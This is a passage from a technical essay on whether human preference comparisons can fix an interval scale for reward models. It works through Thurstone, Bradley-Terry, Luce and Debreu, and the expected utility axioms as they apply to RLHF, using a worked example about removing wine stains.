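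Thurstone called the scale an artificial construct and admitted that he had no idea what physical reality it might have. He defined it as the spacing of the specimens that makes the impressions normally distributed, rather than claiming that they are normal along a scale that already exists. This definition can still fail, because a spacing worked out from the impressions of one specimen should also make the impressions of its neighbours normal. Thurstone believed that only one shape of curve could pass this test, and that identifying it would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. He had no proof that it was the normal curve, but he kept the normal curve because it agreed closely with the data.

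He soon extended his method from weights to values. *The Measurement of Value*, a collection of his papers, includes an application to the relative seriousness of criminal offences. An experimenter who scales weights this way can check the distances on a balance, but there is no such check for offences or for answers about wine stains.

### Three later conditions for a scale

The Bradley-Terry model (1952) requires the odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If B beats A at 7.4 to 1 and C beats B at 2.7 to 1, then C must beat A at 20 to 1. When this holds, each response can be given a score, and adding the gaps between scores is equivalent to multiplying the odds. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic result that the scores have a unique best fit, up to an added constant, only if the comparisons connect every response to every other. If one group of responses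 always beats the rest, this condition fails and the best-fitting gap between the two groups is infinite.

The economist Gerard Debreu assumed no particular curve. His *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gives conditions under which choice probabilities themselves behave like distances. The first is that if people choose a over b at least as often as c over d, they also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. Leads in a race follow the same rule. If Ann's lead over Bob is at least as large as Carol's over Dave, then Ann's lead over Carol is at least as large as Bob's over Dave. The second condition is that if two options are chosen over a third at different rates, then for every rate in between, some option is chosen over the third at exactly that rate.

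With both conditions in place, there is a utility scale on which a larger gap always goes with a higher choice rate, and the scale is unique up to an affine transformation. If people choose a response M over A exactly as often as they choose B over M, then M lies halfway between A and B, whatever curve connects gaps to choice rates. Finding more midpoints in the same way divides the interval into quarters and eighths. The curve is then derived from the measurements, whereas Thurstone and Bradley and Terry had to assume one. This method requires knowing many choice probabilities accurately.

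The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, which covers choices from sets larger than pairs, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Each option then has a positive value v, and its probability of being chosen is v divided by the total for the set. For pairs, this is the Bradley-Terry model with r equal to the logarithm of v. The axiom is a strong assumption. If people choose C over B 73% of the time and we add a near-copy of C, the axiom predicts that B's share will fall from 27% to 16%, although we might expect the two copies to split C's share and leave B's unchanged.

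Luce's version also exposes a gap in the argument that frequencies settle the scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes v as the utility and the reward r as its logarithm. The wine-stain rewards of 0, 2 and 3 correspond to v values of 1, 7.4 and 20.1. The steady model has the higher average reward, as before, but the erratic model has the higher average v, 10.5 to 7.4. Both sets of numbers predict exactly the same choices, the rewards through their differences and the v values through their ratios. Choice frequencies alone therefore don't determine which set to average. Averaging the rewards requires the further assumption that equal choice rates mean equal differences in value, when they could also mean equal ratios.

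### How errors can add information

Among those who accept that assumption, Skalse and colleagues give the most exact account of what an observer can learn from noisy comparisons. In their model, a judge compares stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the probability of preferring one stretch to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula applied to total rewards, with a known steepness. They again assume unlimited data, so the observer learns each probability exactly.

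Their Theorem 3.8 shows that comparisons between any two possible stretches determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof idea is to compare a one-step stretch with an empty one, whose total reward is zero. The log-odds of choosing the one-step stretch, divided by the steepness, equal the reward of that step, so even the zero of the scale is known. Theorem 3.9 shows that comparisons between complete runs from the start leave undetermined only the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach, and a kind of potential shaping that adds the same constant to the total of every run. Chat data resemble this second case, with a separate constant for each prompt.

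Theorem 3.10 is about a judge who never errs. Such a judge's comparisons always leave the reward open to rescaling by a positive factor, and in some tasks they leave it open to any monotone transformation that keeps zero at zero. Where a task falls between these limits depends on how its steps combine. If the judge can compare two steps worth B each with one step worth A followed by one worth C, the judge's choice shows (ignoring discounting) whether twice B exceeds A plus C, much as laying rods end to end shows which pair is longer. A single answer has no steps to combine, so a perfect judge of the wine-stain answers reveals only their order.

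So a judge who makes mistakes gives more information than one who doesn't, but only if the mistakes are of the right kind. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies "very heavily" on the precise structure of the noise and on infinite data, and that many other kinds of noise do not reveal gaps in value at all.

If C is better than B and B is better than A, annotators who always know which answer is better but click the wrong button 10% of the time will choose B over A, C over B and C over A 90% of the time each. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these frequencies, because odds of 9 to 1 for each of the first two pairs would require odds of 81 to 1 for C over A, not 9 to 1. With equal data on each pair, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0, 1.6 and 3.3, which are evenly spaced whatever the true gaps were. An engineer who looked only at these scores would see an interval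 scale whose spacing came entirely from the fitting formula.

### The choice of curve

Sun and colleagues give the usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry model for reward modelling. Each response has a true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model. They say the logistic curve is popular because it is convenient and fits better, but they cite work on rating players in games, which isn't evidence about annotators reading responses.

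The two curves agree closely over the middle of the range. The table gives the gap for each choice rate under each curve, scaled so that a 75% rate is a gap of 1.

| Choice rate | Gap, logistic noise | Gap, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The logistic and normal curves differ at high win rates. Under logistic noise, improving a response from a 99% win rate to 99.9% adds as much value as improving it from 50% to 91%. Under normal noise, it adds as much as going from 50% to 78%. Policy training pushes towards the top of the scale, so the curves differ in the region that matters most.

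Whether we assume logistic or normal noise can change which policy we judge better. Suppose people choose B over A 99.9% of the time and C over B 75% of the time. The steady model always gives B, while the erratic model gives C 84% of the time and A 16%. With logistic noise the steady model is better, because the erratic one would have to give C at least 86% of the time to match it. With normal noise that threshold is 82%, so the erratic model is better. If the erratic model instead gave A and C equally often, the two assumptions would agree, because the result would depend only on whether people choose B over A more often than they choose C over B.

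In principle, data can settle which curve is right, as Thurstone and Debreu both saw, because the gaps in value between answers must add up. If B beats A 75% of the time and C beats B 75% of the time, then C should beat A 90.0% of the time on the logistic curve and 91.1% on the normal curve. Telling those apart takes about 3,000 judgements of A against C, even if we know the first two rates exactly. The curves differ far more at the extremes. Two successive steps of 99% imply that about one annotator in 9,800 would prefer A to C on the logistic curve, and fewer than two in a million on the normal curve. But nobody is going to collect enough judgements of one pair of answers to measure rates that low.

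### Differences that are easy to see

A wrong curve distorts all pairs in the same way, and a better curve could correct it. Uneven noise is a worse problem. Sun and colleagues assume in their derivation that the difference in bias has the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses. If so, a difference of a given size is equally hard to see in every case, and an 88% choice rate always means the same gap.

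Suppose a medical answer contains a dangerous error, and correcting it would be worth 10 on the true scale. Only 70% of annotators notice the error, and the rest choose the dangerous answer because it reads more smoothly. In another pair, the answers differ by one spelling mistake worth 0.1, and 99% of annotators notice it. The fitted reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for the medical error and log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, for the spelling mistake. The medical correction is worth a hundred times as much but gets less than a fifth of the reward. Training on these rewards with a KL penalty at λ = 1 would multiply the odds of the correct spelling by 99 and the odds of the correct medical advice by 2.3. If the annotators who missed the errors flipped a coin instead, the gaps would be 1.7 and 5.3, and the spelling correction would still get the larger reward.

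Thurstone's equation shows why this happens. The choice rate depends on the gap divided by the noise, so one pair's choice rate cannot separate the two. The equation also explains why small flaws can be so conspicuous. Two answers that are identical except for a typo make highly correlated impressions, because an annotator in a generous mood will think better of both. If each impression has a standard deviation of 1 and the gap is 0.1, annotators choose the better answer 53% of the time when the impressions are independent, but 99% of the time when their correlation is 0.999. Pairs of answers sampled from one model tend to overlap in this way.

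Thurstone's less restrictive cases offer a remedy in principle, because they give each specimen its own dispersion. His follow-up paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, gives a criterion for deciding whether a set of data needs them. His equation can reproduce the medical example if the noise in the medical comparison is about 440 times the noise in the spelling one. But estimating dispersions requires repeated judgements on overlapping pairs, and a standard reward model returns only one number per response, so it cannot also report a dispersion.

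Direct comparisons would also expose the problem. Suppose annotators choose between a medically sound answer with a spelling mistake and a dangerous answer without one. The fitted gaps imply that 2% will choose the sound answer, but 70% will if everyone who notices the danger cares more about it than about spelling. With enough such pairs in the training data, the fitted gaps would have to change, and they would then no longer match the original choice rates. The view that frequencies measure strength is therefore safer when annotators compare many kinds of difference against one another than when each kind of flaw appears mostly on its own.

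### One judgement per pair

Thurstone required enough judgements of each pair to calculate how often one item is chosen over the other. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of competing models, comes close to meeting this requirement. Sun and colleagues report 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward-model data, by contrast, N responses typically come with N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in only one. Estimating a separate score for every response would require a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

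No pair has a choice frequency under these conditions. If B wins its only comparison with A, the penalty for that result is 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that, without some restraint, the fit could push the gap towards infinity.

The gaps between scores stay limited because the network cannot set each one separately. Imagine 100 comparisons about 100 different stains, where one answer in each pair includes a warning about hot water and annotators choose that answer 88 times. A network that detects no other relevant difference will add about 2 to the score of an answer with the warning. The 88% is a frequency over a class of pairs, and the network's features determine which pairs belong to that class. Suppose all twelve exceptions concern white cotton, where hot water is harmless. A better network that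 detects this can predict every choice, so its gaps will grow until training stops. They grow because the network predicts the annotators' preferences better, not because those preferences have become stronger.

Sun and colleagues try to prove that the method works anyway. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. They then show that, as the number of comparisons grows, a neural network predicts the choice probabilities more accurately and its reward gaps converge to the true ones over a large part of the embedding space. Under these assumptions, the result answers the worry about single judgements, because smoothness lets judgements of similar pairs substitute for repeated judgements of the same pair.

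One limitation of the proof is that its bound on the reward error includes a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a choice probability. Mistaking 50% for 50.5% changes the estimated reward gap by 0.02, while mistaking 99% for 99.5% changes it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. Thurstone noted that psychological scales rest on barely perceptible differences, and he weighted his equations for the same reason. His formula gives an observed 55% almost nine times the weight of an observed 99%.

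The other limit is the speed of convergence, which depends on the length of the embedding. With one plausible setting for the smoothness, the main term shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the embedding's length. A thousand times more data cuts the term by a factor of 32 at d = 4, but by less than 3% at d = 1,000, which is closer to the embeddings of language models. This is only an upper bound, and real answers may vary along far fewer dimensions, but the theorem gives no reason to think that existing data sets are large enough. Sun and colleagues don't need them to be, because they go on to argue that a reward model only has to preserve the ranking.

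Kaufmann and colleagues defend the gaps between scores more directly, in an appendix on how standard models learn preference strength from choices alone. They argue that the usual training loss is lowest when a model predicts the true choice probabilities. A single reward function also forces the scores to be transitive, and a smooth network gives similar answers similar scores, which keeps the gaps finite. They add that RLHF would struggle if its gaps were arbitrary. That last argument is weak, since methods that replace the gaps with percentiles have done as well or better.

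Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the claim on synthetic data, where the true utilities are known. They measured the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps in utility, where 0 means no information about size and 1 means perfect recovery up to a change of unit. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored reliably above 0 on all the synthetic data sets, including one whose simulated annotators never made mistakes. That data set had no inconsistent choices, so the model's information about gap sizes must have come from how the network generalised over the items' attributes. The result supports the appendix's claim that networks pick up preference strength, but it doesn't show that they get it from choice frequencies. Kaufmann and colleagues call the information indirect and possibly weak and noisy.

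### Testing the gaps against people

Some evidence from real annotators concerns agreement rates. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a data set with 5,323 prompts in which four people judged each pair. Their method adds a second demand to the Bradley-Terry fit, that pairs with more agreement should get larger gaps than pairs with less. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, this raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley-Terry, and it matched the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. When they shuffled the strength information at random, the gain on RewardBench 2 disappeared, so the agreement rates were doing the work. (Strength ratings and response times, which they also tried, are separate signals that annotators have to supply.)

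They also used the average of the four judgements as the target probability in the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the approach the frequency view most directly recommends. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.4 points, while a variant that used agreement as the target gained 0.5. Neither change was statistically significant. Together, the results suggest that agreement indicates which gaps are larger, but that converting the rates into distances with the logistic curve adds little. However, four votes give only a rough estimate of a choice rate. A pair with a true choice rate of 88% produces a unanimous vote 60% of the time, and a pair at 99% does so 96% of the time, so one unanimous vote hardly distinguishes them.

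Evidence that people depart from the assumed choice model is older and mostly concerns demonstrations, where a system infers a reward by watching someone act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to observable differences between human data and data simulated under the standard assumptions. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021 in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. It is unclear how far these findings carry over to comparisons, but reward models also infer rewards by assuming how choices arise from them and working backwards.

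Cycles are the most serious departure, because no curve can fit them. Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, each slightly more accurate and slightly duller than the one before. Annotators may not notice the small differences in accuracy between X and Y or between Y and Z, so they choose X over Y and Y over Z for the livelier prose. The difference in accuracy between X and Z is plain, and they choose Z. If each of these preferences holds 60% of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Debreu's condition also fails. It requires that if X beats Y more than half the time, X does at least as well against Z as Y does, but here X beats Z only 40% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues list transitivity among the helpful biases of a reward model, but in this case it would erase three real preferences.

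Sun and colleagues note that earlier critics questioned the Bradley-Terry model over transitivity. Standard data are badly suited to settling the question. When each response appears in only one comparison, the data contain no triples, so they can't contain a cycle. They also can't be used to check whether odds multiply along a chain or whether gaps add up. Testing the conditions that Bradley and Terry, Debreu and Luce laid down requires deliberately collecting overlapping comparisons and repeating them.

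For data sets without known utilities, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on all the data and treating its gaps as the truth when judging models trained on less. That is useful for comparing training methods, but it assumes that the Bradley-Terry gaps are right. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between predicted and actual choice rates, also can't establish that the gaps measure value. The fitted gaps of 0.85 and 4.6 are perfectly calibrated, because they correctly predict that 70% of annotators will choose the sound medical advice and 99% the correct spelling. A developer who wants to know how much more the medical advice matters needs evidence about value that doesn't depend on how many people spotted the difference.

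## The view that preferences over gambles fix the scale

Choices that involve risk can show how much better one response is than another, even if people never make a mistake in ranking them. Suppose someone with a stained shirt can have either response B for certain or a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. They will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0, and at some value in between they will be indifferent. If that break-even chance is 2/3, B lies two thirds of the way from A to C, as on the scale (0, 2, 3), and if it is 1/3, B lies one third of the way, as on (0, 1, 3). The erratic model gives C only half the time, so a person whose break-even chance is 2/3 would prefer the steady model, while a person whose break-even chance is 1/3 would prefer the erratic one.

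*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compare any two gaps in value using gambles. The step from Q up to P is as large as the step from S up to R if a coin flip between P and S is exactly as good as a coin flip between Q and R. Unequal odds express other ratios. If the step from A to B is twice the step from B to C, then B for certain is as good as a 2/3 chance of C and a 1/3 chance of A. Pareto had wondered whether people can rank transitions, and gambles let them do so by making ordinary choices.

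### The expected utility theorem

A break-even chance is useful only if the scale it gives also predicts the person's other choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that it does when the person's preferences over gambles meet four conditions, or axioms.

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A.
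- **Continuity:** if C is better than B and B is better than A, some chance of C against A is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If B is better than A, a coin that gives B on heads and C on tails is better than a coin that gives A on heads and C on tails.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. These utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, so they form an interval scale.

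The proof gives the worst response, A, a utility of 0 and the best, C, a utility of 1. By continuity, every other response is as good as some gamble between A and C. Its utility is the chance of C in that gamble, called the break-even chance, which is 2/3 for B. Suppose a gamble gives A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C a quarter of the time. Independence lets us replace B with its equally good gamble between A and C. The total chance of C is then 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, which is also the original gamble's average utility. Every gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of C, and a higher chance is better. The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary, so an affine change is still allowed.

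Bowling and colleagues recall that the independence axiom made economists sceptical of the result. Continuity can fail too. Suppose a fourth response tells the user to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. If someone would not accept any chance of that response, however small, in return for a cleaner shirt, they have no break-even chance, and no finite score for the response will fit their preferences. One can doubt that anyone feels this way, since people accept a tiny risk of dying on the road when they drive to the shop for stain remover. For those who do, Bowling and colleagues point to 1953 work by Melvin Hausner, who dropped continuity and obtained a utility with several dimensions instead of a single number.

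### A language model as a set of gambles

A policy assigns each prompt a gamble over responses, so a developer choosing between two language models is choosing between two sets of gambles. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observe that this matches an older theory of choice under uncertainty, in which an option assigns a gamble to each possible state of the world. An existing theorem therefore applies, with prompts as the states and responses as the outcomes. Their Theorem A.1 shows that a developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a reward r(x, y) for each prompt x and response y such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher expected reward, summed over prompts.

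This is a much better reason to average than convenience is. A developer whose preferences are consistent in this sense already ranks models by an expected reward, whether or not anyone has written it down.

The older theory usually also assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Whitfill and Slocum drop this assumption, because a good answer to a question about wine stains is a bad answer to one about tax law. As a result, r combines how often a prompt comes up with how much a good answer to it matters, and preferences over models cannot separate the two. A rare medical question can have the same rewards as a common spelling question.

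Theorem A.2 establishes how much freedom remains. Two reward functions represent the same preferences over models if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where a is a positive number common to all prompts and b may differ from prompt to prompt. The proof uses the fact that if one mixes two models, the expected reward of the mixture lies between theirs, in proportion to the mixture. If both reward functions rank all models the same way, one total must be an increasing function of the other, and only a straight line keeps every mixture in its place. The slope of that line is a. After we subtract a × r₂ from r₁, every model has the same total left over, which is possible only if the remainder doesn't depend on the response.

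The shift b(x) is the constant that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined, so that gap in the data does no harm. The common factor is a stronger requirement, because it means one prompt can't be rescaled without the others. Suppose a second prompt asks when a tax return is due, and a vague reply scores 0 while the correct date scores 1.5. One model answers the stain question with C and the tax question vaguely, for a total of 3. Another gives B and the correct date, for a total of 3.5. If we double only the stain scores, to (0, 4, 6), the totals become 6 and 5.5, so the developer would now choose the first model, even though preferences over gambles among the stain responses are unchanged and B is still as good as a 2/3 chance of C.

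Only choices that involve both prompts can determine the relative scale of their scores. On the original scores, improving the stain answer from B to C for certain is as good as a 2/3 chance of improving the tax answer, because 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

Two of the training methods described earlier break this condition. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales each prompt by a different factor, and percentiles stretch every prompt to the same range. Whitfill and Slocum make a related mistake with their data, which are the amounts of money that annotators said an improvement was worth. They cite Theorem A.2 to justify dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. But each comparison in their training data comes from one person, so prompts that went to different people get different factors. The division may still be sensible if some annotators simply think in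 larger sums, but the theorem doesn't support that assumption.

Theorem A.1 also excludes some reasonable preferences. Suppose some users ask for a joke about a politician from one party, and others ask for a joke about a politician from the rival party. A developer might be equally happy with a model that writes both jokes and a model that declines both, and prefer either to a model that writes only one. No rewards can express this preference. The two even-handed models together write each joke once and decline each once, as do the two lopsided models, so the two pairs have the same total reward. The even-handed models therefore can't both score higher than both lopsided ones.

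This developer violates the independence axiom. A model that writes each joke half the time, deciding separately for each request, is an equal mixture of the two even-handed models and also of the two lopsided ones. Independence would therefore require it to be better than itself. Few people would call the developer irrational. The problem is that a reward for single responses cannot depend on how the model treats other requests.

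### Tasks with many steps

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the same limits for agents that act repeatedly. Much of the field accepts Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it for Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on the agent's history. In one of their examples, an agent passes through two states that offer the same two actions, and behaves acceptably if it chooses a different action in each. No Markov reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal and no others, for the same reason that no reward captures even-handed joke writing.

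The failure is fairly common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. A follow-up, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), shows that every set of acceptable deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that characterises it.

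Bowling and colleagues then worked out when the hypothesis holds. They start from a person's preferences over gambles on histories (sequences of observations and actions). The four axioms already guarantee a reward, since each step's reward can be the increase in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the step. If the factor is 1 and the two histories are equally likely, the person doesn't care which of them the extra step delays, even if one is far better than the other.

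Their main theorem is that the five axioms hold if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount factor for each step, reproduces the preferences. The reward can be multiplied by any positive constant, but no constant can be added to it, because the empty history has a utility of zero. The two-state example violates the fifth axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

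Ordinary chat training needs only the first four axioms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in the standard setup, the response to one prompt doesn't determine the next prompt, and the reward usually applies to the whole response. The fifth axiom matters when a model works through a long task.

For such tasks, Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.12) that a person's preferences over all lotteries on an agent's complete runs determine the reward up to a positive factor. The only other things left open are the rewards of steps the agent can never reach and potential shaping that adds the same constant to every run's total. Error-free comparisons of the runs themselves can leave much more open, as they did with the dish soap and the solvent, where the choice of cleaner is itself a question about a gamble. In a known environment every policy produces a lottery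 over runs, so knowing all the preferences over lotteries is enough to rank all the policies.

Preferences over lotteries don't fix the unit of the scale, so they give no guidance on λ, the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty is also hard to reconcile with the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either. Suppose the starting model gives three responses equally often and two of them have the same reward. Two policies that each always give one of those two responses are equally good, and each has a KL divergence of 1.10 from the starting model. A policy that gives each response half the time has the same expected reward but a divergence of only 0.41, so the penalised objective ranks it above both.

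Whitfill and Slocum avoid the conflict by treating the penalty as a limit on which models are available rather than as part of what the developer wants. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) handles the closely related bonus for randomness by applying independence only to randomness that comes from outside, before the agent carries out its plan. Whether the bonus violates the axioms or follows from them then depends on which randomness independence covers.

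### What comparisons leave out

The expected utility theorem shows that a consistent person has an interval scale of value. It doesn't show that a reward model has found that scale, because annotators compare finished responses, not gambles, and even honest answers don't determine how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum use this kind of ambiguity to prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the developer's preferred model.

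Checking that a reward model obeys the axioms does not show that its scale is right either. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) writes out the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and applies it to reward learning. One result is that, under stated conditions, a learned reward model has complete and transitive preferences. But any model that returns a single number has these properties, because numbers are ordered, and ranking gambles by average score also satisfies independence and continuity. A reward model that scores the wine-stain responses (0, 1, 3) therefore obeys the axioms even if every annotator's true scale is (0, 2, 3).

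The information would have to come from a different question, one about gambles. If correcting the dangerous medical error in the earlier example is worth 10 and correcting the spelling mistake is worth 0.1, then on a gambling scale, correcting the spelling for certain is as good as a 1% chance of correcting the medical advice. The fitted Bradley-Terry gaps, 0.85 for the medical error and 4.6 for the spelling mistake, would put the break-even chance above 100%. An annotator who has overlooked the medical error will get the gamble wrong too, but one who knows about both flaws can answer it.

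Whitfill and Slocum mention ratings derived from lottery choices as a subject for future work. The answers to such questions can contradict one another, so they can test the theory as well as supply a scale. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, that is better than C. A person finds B as good as a 2/3 chance of C, and C as good as a 3/4 chance of D, with A as the alternative each time. Then B must be as good as a 1/2 chance of D, because 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. If the person says 60%, no scale fits all three answers. Bradley-Terry scores can be tested in a similar way, by checking that odds multiply along a chain, but that takes many judgements of each pair, whereas this test takes three answers from one person. People may not be able to give stable answers, though, because a 2/3 chance of a good paragraph about laundry is an unfamiliar thing to judge.

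### Does gambling utility measure strength of preference?

Suppose a person says that the step from A to B is half as large as the step from B to C, so their strengths of preference for A, B and C are (0, 1, 3). The same person hates uncertainty and won't exchange B for a gamble between A and C unless it offers C at least 2/3 of the time, so their gambling scale is (0, 2, 3). The four axioms allow this difference because they concern only choices among gambles.

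Economists saw the problem soon after von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that their utility is measured by choices under risk, while the older idea of measurable satisfaction depends on judgements about differences, and that we have no reason to expect the two to agree. In 1958 William Baumol described the new utility as a cardinal measure that was really ordinal. Its purpose is to predict how a person ranks lottery tickets, and its cardinal form is convenient for doing so.

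The philosophical dispute began in 1955, when John Harsanyi used gambling utilities in an argument about how to add up the welfare of different people. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s, and John Weymark later developed his objection. If we replace each average V on the scale (0, 2, 3) by e^V, the steady model's 2 becomes 7.4, the erratic one's 1.5 becomes 4.5, and all gambles keep their places in the ranking. The values of the three responses become 1, 7.4 and 20.1, so the larger step is now from B to C instead of from A to B. Both scales fit the person's choices perfectly. The affine scale is unique only among scales that rank gambles by their plain average, and the theorem gives no reason to think that strengths of preference must behave that way.

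Harsanyi answered that the risks people will take for something are good evidence of how much it matters to them. This is often true. Someone who would accept a 10% chance of ruining a shirt to remove a stain probably cares more about the stain than someone who would accept only 1%. But the first person may be bolder, and we can't tell from their choices which explanation is right.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, side with Harsanyi in passing. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a coin flip for $2,000,000, and they suggest that one reason is that the larger sum is less than twice as good as the smaller. They therefore treat the utility curve that fits this choice as a measure of benefit. Ellsberg would have said that the curve may also reflect a dislike of risk. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, avoid the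 issue by treating reward as notation. A utility of 4.3 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences. On this account, "C is one point better than B" is shorthand for some choices among gambles, not a claim about feelings.

For a developer who only wants to rank policies by the gambles they offer, this is enough. The gambling scale predicts the ranking by construction, and the dislike of risk belongs in it. But it's not obvious that a developer faces a gamble at all. If a million people ask about wine stains, the erratic model gives about 500,000 of them a useless answer and 500,000 an excellent one, with very little uncertainty about the totals. On strengths of (0, 1, 3) the erratic model does more good in total, and on gambling scores of (0, 2, 3) each user would have preferred the steady one. (Adding up benefits across users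 raises difficulties of its own.)

In long tasks, the scale fixed by preferences over gambles can conflict with the scale of a Markov reward, because summing rewards over steps also helps to fix the gaps between values. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only by an affine transformation. A developer who wants an agent to prefer a reliable total of 5 to a coin flip between 0 and 11 therefore can't get this by transforming the totals nonlinearly while keeping their order, because no Markov reward produces the transformed totals. When a single response receives one reward, any such transformation is possible.

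### The Allais choices

In 1953, Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people answer in a way no utility scale allows. The first is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first and the 10% chance of five million in the second.

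Two choices in a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets show the conflict. In both choices, one option pays a million on tickets 1 to 11, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1 and five million on tickets 2 to 11. Tickets 12 to 100 pay a million under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second. By independence, tickets that pay the same under both options shouldn't matter, so anyone who takes the certain million in the first choice should also take the 11% chance of a million in the second.

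Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, admitted that he had at first made the inconsistent choices himself. After laying out the tickets in a table, he changed his second answer and concluded that he had corrected an error. On this standard defence, the axioms describe how a careful person should choose, so experiments on how people do choose can't refute them. Bowling and colleagues reply similarly to the psychological evidence against expected utility by distinguishing the goals people express from how they behave in pursuing them.

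The defence fits the theorem better when the preferences are the developer's, as Whitfill and Slocum take them to be, because a developer can decide to be consistent. Reward models, however, learn from annotators. If annotators answered questions about gambles as Allais's respondents did, no scale would fit all their answers, and the developer would have to choose which answers to overrule.

Some developers might also hold to the Allais pattern after reflection. One might spend heavily to cut the share of dangerous answers from 1% to zero but care much less about cutting it from 90% to 89%, although both improvements raise average reward by the same amount. Safety limits also conflict with independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for tasks in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping another above a threshold. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model with at most 1% dangerous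 answers. A model with a helpfulness of 5 and no dangerous answers beats a model with a helpfulness of 9 and 2% dangerous answers. But an equal mixture of the two has a helpfulness of 7 and 1% dangerous answers, so it meets the limit and beats the safe model. Independence would require the safe model to beat the mixture.

A defender of the axioms can describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing after choosing between two long shots, and if we count these as different outcomes, the Allais choices become consistent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) develops a general version of this idea. Preferences that appear to violate the axioms when outcomes include only what happened can satisfy them when outcomes also include what would have happened otherwise. But almost any pattern of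 choice becomes consistent under a fine enough description. A standard reward model also can't use the idea, because it scores one response to one prompt without information about what else the policy might have said.

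## The view that strength of preference must be asked for

People can often say how much better one response is than another without thinking about gambles. Someone with a stained shirt may say that response C is a little better than B and both are far better than A. The fourth view is that a developer who wants this information has to ask for it, because records of which response people picked don't contain it.

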